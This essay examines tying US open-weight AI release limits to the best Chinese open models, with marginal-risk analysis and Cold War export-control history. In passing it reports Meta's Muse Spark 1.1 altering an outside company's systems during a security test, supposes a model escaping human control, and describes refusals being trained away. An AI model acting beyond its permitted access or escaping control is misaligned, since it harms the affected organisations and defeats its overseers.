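# Tying AI release limits to what rival nations have already published

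## What does it mean to tie a release limit to a rival's releases?

A rival-indexed limit restricts the release of AI models above a capability threshold that moves with what another country's developers have published. For example, American companies could freely release models no more capable than the best model a Chinese company had already put online for download. More capable models would face a ban, a licence requirement or a review. The rationale is that a criminal or a hostile state can already download the Chinese model, so withholding an equally capable American one protects nobody and loses American firms customers.

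On 13 July 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Trump administration was discussing a framework to ease the release of American open models, with a cap set at the level of the leading Chinese ones. The administration had not decided who would compare the two countries' models, or how often the cap would change. The next day, a senior official spoke of "plenty of ongoing work" beyond an executive order on AI that Trump had signed in June, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open models, had recently pitched the administration a framework for such models. It is unclear whether the cap came from that pitch.

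By early December 2026 the administration had not announced such a cap. In August it took the simpler course of leaving open models out of its new testing framework.

### Open and closed weights

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output is good, and this accounts for most of the cost of building a model. Anyone who has the file, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model.

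The best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed-weight, which means the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the weights. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains that the company decides who gets access and can shut it off at any time. The company can also screen requests, refuse some of them and keep records of who asked for what.

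The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for download, and users can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) points out that the developer need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. "Open-weight" is therefore the more exact term, though officials and journalists often write "open-source" for the same thing. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* recounts how Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts open models, tried to use commercial AI tools to defend itself during a hacking attempt in July. The tools' guardrails against hacking blocked the work, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead.

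Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The copies sit on machines the developer cannot see or switch off, and a user with some skill can train away the refusals the developer built in. A government can forbid its own companies to use a published model, which may matter a good deal commercially, but copies stay in circulation, and the people a safety rule is meant to stop are the least likely to delete them. So any limit on open release has to take effect before the release, whereas an official who wrongly approves a hosted model can reverse the decision the next day.

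### From the June directive to the August framework

When a company hosts a model without publishing its weights, the government can still restrict who uses it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both of which were closed. Screening every user proved too complex, eNCA reported, so Anthropic took the models offline for everyone until 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

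The episode helped Chinese developers. Knowledge Atlas, better known as Z.ai, released the latest version of its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model nobody could withdraw. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in one day of trading in Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2026). American open developers were already worried about losing ground to China, and a cap at the Chinese level would have let them compete while still limiting what they could release.

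The standard for comparison changed four days after the Washington Post's report, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days, and that it planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the model as just about as good as American technology, and reported that its arrival had revived efforts inside the administration to keep Chinese models out of the country. On 23 July, however, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test that found its hacking ability well below that of other frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence, according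 to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

On 4 August officials briefed leading AI companies on the framework that the June executive order had called for. It sets up voluntary testing before release, and a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework applies only to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, which in practice probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework also includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

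Chinese open models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). This was close to inevitable because the framework depends on developers who want the US government's goodwill, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that "China doesn't care about that."

The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. Xinhua, drawing on American press accounts, added that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Outsiders cannot check the framework's wording. The White House had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) examined what he called a de facto licensing system in *The Many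 Open Questions*. Most recently, in November, officials were discussing whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Mandatory disclosure would discourage reliance on Chinese models without a new restriction.

### The rule as a formula

The July idea fits on one line. Let P(t) be the set of open-weight models that the rival nation's developers have published by time t, and let c(x) be the measured capability of a model x. The limit is then

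L(t) = max { c(x) : x in P(t) } + m

The reference model is the model that attains the maximum. The margin m can be positive, zero or negative. A home developer's model y is within the limit if c(y) ≤ L(t).

Suppose that testers score models on a single scale and the reference model gets 150. With m = 0, home developers may publish anything up to 150. A cautious government might choose m = −5, which gives a limit of 145 and leaves room for measurement error. A government that wanted its own open models to be the world's first choice might choose m = +5 and allow 155, but home developers could then publish something more capable than what is already in circulation. If the rival then publishes a model that scores 158, the three limits rise to 158, 153 and 163.

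Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a model that enters P(t) never leaves it. L(t) can therefore rise but not fall, unless testers revise an old score or officials change the margin. Home developers cannot raise it by improving their own models. P(t) contains only what the rival has published, so a Chinese company could offer a far better model through a hosted service without changing the limit for American open models.

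Kimi K3 shows why this last condition matters. Between its launch on 17 July and the planned release of its weights, people could use it only through services Moonshot controlled. If the cap had risen at launch, American companies could have published an equally strong model before K3 was available for download, and Moonshot might still have decided not to release K3's weights. By the rule's logic, the cap should rise when the weights are released.

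K3 also shows that c(x) combines several capabilities. K3 nearly matches the American frontier in general use but falls well short of it in hacking, so a cap "at the level of K3" could mean either level. The careful version of the rule sets a separate limit for each dangerous ability, and a home model must stay within all of them. The reference model for hacking might then come from one Chinese company and the reference model for biology from another. Testers would have many models to track. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* profiles four notable Chinese families of open-weight models and describes a field driven by a wide range of actors.

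The two questions left open in July, how often the cap moves and who measures, correspond to t and c(x) in the formula. If officials recompute the limit every six months, the limit in force on a given day is the one from the last review, and it may already be out of date. Whoever determines c(x) also determines what companies may publish. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, since it had already helped to test K3. But the August framework gives reviews to an assortment of officials instead of a single agency, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Companies would have reason to lobby over a score that determines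 whether they may release a product, so the tester's independence would matter more under this rule than it does under voluntary testing.

### Ceiling or exemption

The formula sets the release limit but does not determine what happens to a model above it. Two rules that treat such models quite differently can therefore be described the same way.

A ceiling forbids or restricts the release of models above the line. An exemption frees models at or below the line from some other rule, such as a compulsory safety review for every powerful model. Models above the line still face that rule, which may be strict or mild.

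If the rival stops publishing, a ceiling prevents home developers from releasing better models, however safe, until the rival publishes better ones, while an exemption still lets them release better models that pass the ordinary review. An exemption has the same effect as a ceiling if the ordinary rule is a flat ban on open release, and it has no effect if there is no ordinary rule.

The July proposal, as reported, could be read as an exemption, because it was a framework to "ease" release, or as a ceiling, because it set a "cap". An exemption would have changed little, since no general US rule stopped a company from publishing weights at the time and the June order's review was voluntary. But American developers did have reason to fear a sudden directive like the one Anthropic had received. The cap would therefore have worked mainly as a safe harbour, a promise that the government would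 not step in as long as a developer stayed below the line. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also proposed a safe harbour for American open weights in October, in answer to the Chinese ones. However, the cap would also have marked a level above which publication was suspect, which American open developers had not faced before.

The August exemption is different because it depends on how a company releases a model, regardless of what Chinese companies have published. It would cover even an American open model far stronger than K3, so it is more generous than the cap discussed in July. If officials extend the framework to open models, they will need to decide what level of capability triggers a review. They could set it at the level of the best Chinese open model.

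### What else a limit could follow

A moving limit does not have to follow a rival, and a limit does not have to move.

| The limit follows | Limit at time t | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival nation's published models | Best open-weight model from the rival, plus or minus a margin | A publication by the rival's developers |
| Anyone's published models | Best open-weight model from any country, plus or minus a margin | A publication anywhere, including at home |
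| The home frontier | Best home model, open or closed, minus a margin | Progress by home developers |
| A fixed level | A number written into the rule | An amendment |

A fixed level is the easiest kind of limit to write and obey, but it goes out of date quickly. Guancha reported that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued in August that a regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours of being finalized. He was arguing against regulation, but his point equally supports a threshold that updates itself.

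A limit tied to the home frontier updates itself. It might let a company publish a model once the best closed model at home is a set distance ahead. That would keep the newest abilities unpublished for a while, whatever the rival does. The phrase "state-of-the-art" in the August framework works roughly this way for closed models. What counts as state-of-the-art changes as the leading companies advance, so a model that needs testing this year might not need it next year.

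A limit tied to a rival's releases most closely resembles one tied to anyone's releases. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a US export regulation that the government later dropped, had a provision of the second kind. In mid-2026 the two limits would have been about the same, since the best open models were very largely Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios. Several Western companies released open models in a single week that autumn, according to Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*. If one of these models overtook the Chinese ones, only the limit tied to anyone's releases would rise.

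If the limit counts releases from every country, including the home country, and the margin is positive, home developers can raise the limit by themselves. Suppose the best open model scores 150 and the margin is 5. A home developer may publish a model that scores 155, which becomes the new reference, so the next developer may publish at 160. The limit rises by 5 each time, even if no foreign company releases anything. Excluding home developers from the count solves this problem. Counting only the rival's releases also solves it, but ignores allied and neutral countries as well, which is harder to justify on safety grounds. A hacker can use a capable model from any country. If foreign releases make a restriction at home useless, a French release does so as much as a Chinese one, so a rule that counts only Chinese releases must rest partly on competition with China.

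## Does a rival's release make one's own restriction pointless?

The case for a rival-indexed limit is an argument about futility. For a single dangerous use, such as hacking, it goes like this:

1. The rival's published model can do the same harmful things as the home developer's model.
2. The people who would misuse the home model can get the rival's model and run it.
3. Publishing a second model adds no users, no support and no ease of use.
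4. Withholding the home model has real costs in market share, research and security.

If all four premises hold, the restriction costs something and prevents nothing.

Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate have reasoned this way. When the June order restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that prompted the restriction, The Next Web reported. Supporters of open weights made a similar argument a month later. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true, which can vary from one pair of models to the next.

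### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the new model available minus the expected harm without it. Call the rival's published model A and the home developer's unpublished model B. Then

M(B) = H(A and B available) − H(only A available)

For one kind of misuse, the harm H is roughly n × p × d, where n is the number of attackers who can get a suitable model running, p is the chance that an attacker succeeds with it, and d is the average damage from a success. Adding model B adds no harm, so M(B) = 0, if it leaves all three unchanged. The capability score used to tie a release limit to rivals' models gives information mostly about p and hardly any about n.

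The idea of judging a release by the risk it adds spread through AI policy in 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models add to deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. They proposed six steps: name the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also cautioned that their framework could not settle a release decision, because it gives no way to weigh benefits against risks.

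In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications office, NTIA (2024), advised the government to monitor open models without mandating restrictions. Its report included a comparison between future open models and the weights already in circulation, which a limit tied to rivals' releases would need. But NTIA warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It also admitted that quantifying marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult", as Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) noted. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

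That consensus left open what to compare a model with. A strong open model may add a lot of risk compared with web search and almost none compared with Kimi K3. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. A release limit tied to what a rival nation has published uses a post-AI baseline that counts only that nation's open models.

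### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B get the same score on a hacking test. The numbers here are invented. Each year 1,000 criminals want to use an open model for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Running A takes a large rented cluster of computers, and only 100 of the criminals have the money and skill to do it. Each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a success does $1 million of damage. With only A available, the expected harm is 100 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

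B runs on a single workstation, so 300 of the criminals can use it, including the 100 who could already run A. Their chance of success is still 10 per cent, because the models are equally capable. The expected harm rises to $30 million, and B's marginal risk is $20 million a year. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption about B | Attackers, before and after | Chance of success, before and after | Harm, before and after | Marginal risk |
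|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A in every respect | 100, 100 | 10%, 10% | $10m, $10m | $0 |
| Cheaper to run | 100, 300 | 10%, 10% | $10m, $30m | $20m |
| Easier to adapt for attacks | 100, 100 | 10%, 15% | $10m, $15m | $5m |
| Cheaper to run, but hosts already rent out A cheaply | 280, 300 | 10%, 10% | $28m, $30m | $2m |
| Cheaper to run, and defenders use it to fix flaws | 100, 300 | 10%, 3% | $10m, $9m | −$1m |

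A cap based on the test score would allow B in every row. Whether that is a mistake depends on running costs, rental markets and defenders, none of which the score measures.

Fake sexual images of real people are an actual example of the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open image models considerable, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop, because a model adapted to a particular person makes the job much easier for non-experts. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

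### Can the rival's model do the same harm?

A rival's release can sometimes make a restriction pointless. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed how much harm it would add beyond what DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models already made possible, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge, and that the leading Chinese open models did about as well. On that evidence, withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit access to biological knowledge.

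An overall score can hide a large difference in one dangerous field, though, as K3's did in hacking. Separate limits for each field would stop a home model that equals A on average but is far stronger in biology. They would still miss cases where two models have equal hacking scores but one is better at finding flaws and the other at writing the code to exploit them. An attacker can download both and use each for what it does best. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied AI companies that allow themselves to relax their precautions when a competitor's are weaker. They argued that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if combining two risky models doesn't help an attacker, and they thought that unlikely.

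Common safeguards, such as trained refusals, matter less than one might expect. An expert can train away a model's refusals and post the altered copy for everyone else, so a model that refuses more at launch may be no safer a week later. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University describes how a researcher asked a Chinese model without refusals how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

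Information that a developer leaves out of the training data is harder to put back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better. A user can still give such a model the missing information. Even so, if model A's developer filtered out dangerous biology and model B's developer did not, B adds risk even if their general scores are close.

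### Can the same people get it and run it?

Anyone can download K3, since Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, but an ordinary computer has far too little memory to run it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Other open models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

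Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. An American model with K3's abilities at a fiftieth of its size would stay within a cap set at K3's level, but it would give those abilities to many people who cannot run K3. In practice, the futility argument seems most likely to fail this way, because developers work hard to make models smaller and cheaper.

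Criminals can also rent the necessary computers from cloud companies, and some services host open models ready to use. The more easily an attacker can rent A, the less B adds. But governments can regulate cloud companies even though they can't control copies on private computers. MacCarthy makes this point against the common claim that a ban on a published model would stop only law-abiding Americans. He also compares such a ban to gun control, but that argument is weaker because guns, unlike models, can't be copied for free. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

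In the same month, the Trump administration considered both restricting Chinese models and letting American open models match their capabilities. These ideas are in tension. If restrictions led American hosts to drop K3, fewer criminals could use it, so an equally capable American model would add more risk. More effective restrictions on K3 would therefore weaken the case for using it as the reference for American releases.

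### What does a second model add?

Williams and colleagues list two more conditions for misuse to stay the same: attackers have to know that the rival's model can help them, and they have to be able to switch to it easily. They consider both questionable. A criminal may use the famous model instead of the most dangerous one, or keep using whatever already works with their other software. A release by a well-known American company would come with publicity, tutorials and compatible tools. Awareness is probably not much of an obstacle for K3, which made headlines worldwide, but it could be for an obscure model that is strong in biology.

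Language probably matters little for hacking, since the leading Chinese models work well in English, but it could matter for fraud. If B writes convincing Hungarian and A does not, B helps a swindler in Budapest in a way A cannot, even though the two models are equally good at everything else.

Distrust of Chinese models mostly deters lawful users. A hospital or a bank may avoid K3 because its lawyers worry about future restrictions or because it fears hidden flaws. Hackers are unlikely to worry about future restrictions. Releasing an equivalent American model would therefore add mostly lawful users, which supports the argument that restricting it does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

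Lawful users can still have accidents, however. Bad medical advice, or encouragement of someone who is suicidal, does more damage as more people use a model, so Williams and colleagues expect total harm to rise when a second risky model gains its own users. The same applies to models that act on their own in harmful ways. In their example, a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. If a second model has the same chance independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. Real models share methods and flaws, so the risks are unlikely to be fully independent, but the second model still adds risk unless it fails in exactly the same circumstances as the first. MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, and K3's availability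 does not reduce the risk that the successor might do something similar.

### What does holding back cost?

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies set out the benefits of open models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The arrival of K3 and reports that Washington might restrict Chinese models prompted the letter. It had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI.

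The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying top prices, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but wrote that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers use advanced AI, and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company misses. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

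In July, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model when closed ones refused to help, which supports the point about defenders. But in Anthropic's reply of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that wide access necessarily favours defence. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to deliver. Both views could be right in their own fields, because a software company can often send out a fix within days and a vaccine maker cannot.

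The signatories gave no figures for the costs of restriction, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open models. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies such as Replit build products on other firms' models and would welcome lower prices (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, had to deny wanting to shield that business from competition (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

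The argument also has an internal problem. If A and B are interchangeable, lawful users lose little when B stays unpublished, because they can use A. A university laboratory that wants to study a model's inner workings, for example, can use K3. The losses then fall mainly on B's developer, which loses customers, and on its country, which loses influence. If instead B is worth having because it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt, criminals will benefit from those qualities too.

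The argument works best when B differs from A only in ways that matter to lawful users, such as being American. A defence contractor that cannot use Chinese software gains a lot from an American equivalent, while a ransomware gang gains nothing. This is a respectable case for the cap, but it is narrower than the claim that a model with an equal score is always harmless to publish.

### Low marginal risk and total risk

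Suppose that B's marginal risk is zero and that A alone causes $10 million of harm a year. Society would still have to decide whether to accept that harm. If A could help someone start a pandemic, the danger might be intolerable with or without B. Blocking B would then be a poor remedy, but the government would still need measures that work against both models, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

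A marginal risk of zero can also mislead when two developers each cite the other's release. Once both models are out, withdrawing either A or B alone would prevent nothing, even if withdrawal were possible. Each has a marginal risk of zero, yet together they account for the whole $10 million. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the cancer. Each mining company can truthfully claim that its own dust made no difference, but some courts hold all of them liable anyway.

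China and the United States could each end up with a release standard that depends partly on the other's releases. Tse and colleagues advise open developers to compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, and to apply lighter checks if it is well below the closed frontier, which is American. An American cap would in turn follow Chinese open models. Tse and colleagues also keep fixed red lines, which suspend a release whatever other developers have done. The American cap, as reported in July, had no equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small additions can build up over many releases.

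For these reasons some critics would test every sufficiently capable model, regardless of its origin or how it is released. Amodei wants such tests to be mandatory, with an exemption for weaker models. Özcan and colleagues would base release on demonstrated safety rather than precedent. An article in Just Security proposes letting Chinese models into the American market on the same terms as American ones. Testing catches models that a comparison with a rival misses, including those that cause accidents and those that are dangerous in the same way as one already published.

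Even with testing, blocking a model that fails may prevent very little if a rival's model that would fail the same test is already on thousands of disks. Supporters of testing disagree about how much a government can do about the rival's model. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through hosts and cloud companies. Amodei expects little from stopping American businesses from using such models, because those businesses are not the likely attackers. He argues that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

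MacCarthy adds that the United States would have more leverage over China if every model had to pass American tests to enter the American market. That would give restraint a value that M(B) omits, because the formula holds the rival's releases fixed. There is some evidence that they are not fixed. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai cited the risk of misuse when it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, and it published the full weights only after safety evaluations. But Z.ai did this on its own initiative, so it doesn't prove that American restraint would lead other Chinese developers to do the same.

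## How did export law decide that a foreign equivalent existed?

Exporters made the futility argument to the US government decades before AI companies did. During the Cold War, an American manufacturer needed a licence to sell a fast computer or a precise machine tool to the Soviet Union. If a Swiss firm would sell an equally good one, refusing the licence meant that the American firm lost the sale and the Soviet army still got the machine. Export lawyers call this situation foreign availability.

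Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace the idea to 1969, when Congress first recommended that officials consider foreign supply in licensing. Congress made this a duty in 1979. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on communist states through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994, but American controls were stricter than the other members', and by the mid-1980s this was causing American firms to lose market share. One estimate was that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. Congress strengthened the duty that year and again in 1988.

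### The four criteria

Under *The Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), as Congress later amended it, the Secretary of Commerce had to stop requiring a licence for an item once the Secretary found that "controlled countries", mostly communist states, could get it elsewhere. The finding had four parts, and all four had to hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, defines them in *Part 768* of its regulations:

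- Available in fact: the country makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country.
- From a non-US source: the supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- In sufficient quantity: there is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For a controlled country, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would not add significantly to its military potential.
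- Of comparable quality: the foreign item has the characteristics named in the US control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

Suppose an army needs 500 machine tools. If a Swiss maker can build only 20 a year, the American export control still matters, however good the Swiss tools are, because the army would wait 25 years for the last one. The control would be pointless if a foreign maker had 500 in its warehouse. In the previous section's terms, this is a marginal-risk test in which the only attacker is a particular country's army.

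The foreign source could be an ally. In 1988 Congress added that even if a country had an item on its control list, that alone did not show that the country actually stopped exports of the item.

The table shows how the two main amending acts, *Public Law 99-64* (1985) and *Public Law 100-418* (1988), changed the test and the procedure set by the original act, *Public Law 96-72* (1979).

| Point | 1979 | 1985 | 1988 |
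|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the foreign item | "Sufficient" | "Comparable" | No change |
| An exporter's own statements | Not enough without corroboration | Accepted with reasonable evidence, unless reliable evidence contradicts them | No change |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 90 days, if an official advisory committee makes the claim | Four months, if an exporter makes the claim |
| Defense Department | Not named among the agencies to consult | Commerce must consult it | Commerce does not need its agreement |
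| Time for the President to negotiate with the supplier's government | No limit | Six months, plus up to twelve more | No change |

Most of these changes favoured exporters, but the change in the quality standard is harder to classify. On a plain reading, a foreign computer was of "sufficient" quality if it was good enough to make the control useless, even if the American computer was better. A foreign computer of "comparable" quality had to be about as good as the American one.

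### From claim to decision

After 1988 a case went through these steps:

1. An exporter submitted a claim with evidence, such as foreign catalogues, trade articles, photographs or eyewitness accounts. A technical advisory committee, which brought together industry and government experts, could also certify that an item was available abroad, and the Secretary of Commerce could open a case unprompted.
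2. The Commerce Department announced the case in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Its Office of Foreign Availability, which Congress had created in 1985, gathered evidence from companies, other departments and the intelligence agencies.
3. The Secretary decided whether foreign availability existed, within four months for an exporter's claim. Cases that the Secretary opened had no deadline.
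4. The Secretary sent a positive finding to other departments for review.
5. Within another month, the Secretary published the result. The department then removed the licence requirement, announced that the President was keeping it, or took the matter to CoCom for up to four months.

If the department did not publish a result by the deadline, it lost the power to require a licence for that item. In cases that went to CoCom, it lost that power nine months after the claim.

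The Defense Department could contribute evidence and argue against a finding. After 1988 it could not veto one, but it could still ask the President to overrule it. A separate provision covered disputes over what belonged on the control list. It gave the Secretary of Defense 20 days to refer a dispute to the President, who then had another 20 days to decide.

The President could keep a control despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. The government then had to publish its reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and the President had to negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign sales. If the sales continued after six months, the control ended, unless the President certified to Congress that the talks were making progress and that lifting the control would still be harmful. The control could then stay for another twelve months, for a maximum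 of eighteen months in total.

A successful claim also helped other exporters. When the department freed an item for this reason, it had to free similar items whose technical characteristics did not exceed that item's. This is close to the rule L(t) from the first section, except that the level moved only when someone won a claim.

### How well it worked

By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments but completed just nine. Only two of the nine led to decontrol (removal of the licence requirement) on grounds of foreign availability.

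The process was also slow. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1988) that cases took 16 months on average, although the act had envisaged 90 days. Unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. The department struggled to get evidence and was reluctant to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement. GAO had testified in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as Congress intended.

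Congress responded to these problems in August 1988, six months after GAO's report. It stated that no other department had to agree and reserved $5 million for assessments in the next fiscal year, more than a tenth of the budget for running export controls. The best-known result of the process was the decontrol of a class of personal computers in 1989.

A later case suggests that the delays continued. In May 2009 BIS lifted licence requirements on some thermal cameras, such as those firefighters use, for sales to 36 allied countries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* treats the decision as some evidence that the system could respond to foreign competition. But it also quotes an industry source who said it took three years to get BIS to engage with the issue and three more for BIS to reach agreement with the Defense Department. This is one company's account,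 and the cameras were going to friendly countries.

The delays had a deeper cause than understaffing. In 1988 Congress had also ordered a study of export controls from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), written by a group of computer experts for that study, called the assessment procedure "seriously flawed". Key terms, including "availability-in-fact" and "sufficient quantity", had no satisfactory working definition, so each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns, and there was no quick way to settle the resulting disputes. The study's main panel did not necessarily share the subpanel's conclusions.

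The definitions now in part 768, which date from 1996 or later, only partly solve this problem. They are circular, because a quantity is sufficient if it makes the control ineffective, and whether the control is ineffective depends on the quantity. For a controlled country, officials can avoid the circularity by estimating its military needs, but their estimates may differ. In the machine tool example, the Defense Department might estimate that the army needs 2,000 tools, and the Commerce Department might estimate 300. A Swiss stock of 500 would then be sufficient by Commerce's estimate but not by Defense's. Both estimates may rest on secret intelligence, which the exporter cannot see or challenge.

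The subpanel proposed two ways to avoid such arguments. The first was a checklist that would class computer hardware as a commodity if it met six of eight conditions, including a price below $25,000, a volume below one cubic metre and cumulative production of at least a million units. The second was an expiry date for controls. Unless an agency objected, controls might lapse after ten years on a product costing $1 million or more, and after two years on one costing $4,000 or less. Both methods replace a judgment about a foreign army with facts that anyone can look up, but they could also end controls on a dangerous product because it was cheap or old.

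### What remains of the test

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 act. It keeps, as a statement of policy, the idea that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when the goods are widely available abroad. The repeal removed the statutory deadlines and the rule that a control lapsed if the department missed them.

Part 768 of the export regulations outlasted the Export Administration Act of 1979 and was still in force in June 2026. In *Foreign Availability Assessments*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still invites exporters and advisory committees to submit claims that a foreign equivalent exists. BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation now assesses these claims because the Office of Foreign Availability no longer exists. *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* still cites the 1979 act as BIS's authority.

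Part 768 is outdated in places. It contains instructions for consulting "the former COCOM regime", and its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania, which are now American allies in NATO. It still gives the Secretary four months to decide on an exporter's claim and five to announce the result, but sets no penalty for missing these deadlines. It covers only controls that the government imposes for national security, and it excludes the encryption products that President Clinton removed in 1996.

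An AI developer would therefore find an existing legal procedure, but probably not one that could force a quick decision. The procedure also doesn't fit the July proposal directly, because it only removes existing licence requirements, and publishing weights needed no licence. The four criteria are more useful as a checklist for designing a new rule.

### Applying the criteria to model weights

Suppose that an American developer wants to publish a model and argues that Kimi K3 is already equivalent.

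Availability in fact is easy to prove. In the 1980s, claimants collected sales receipts, brochures and reports from people who had seen a machine running in a foreign factory. For K3, an official can download the weights. Availability was harder to prove while Moonshot offered K3 only through its own services.

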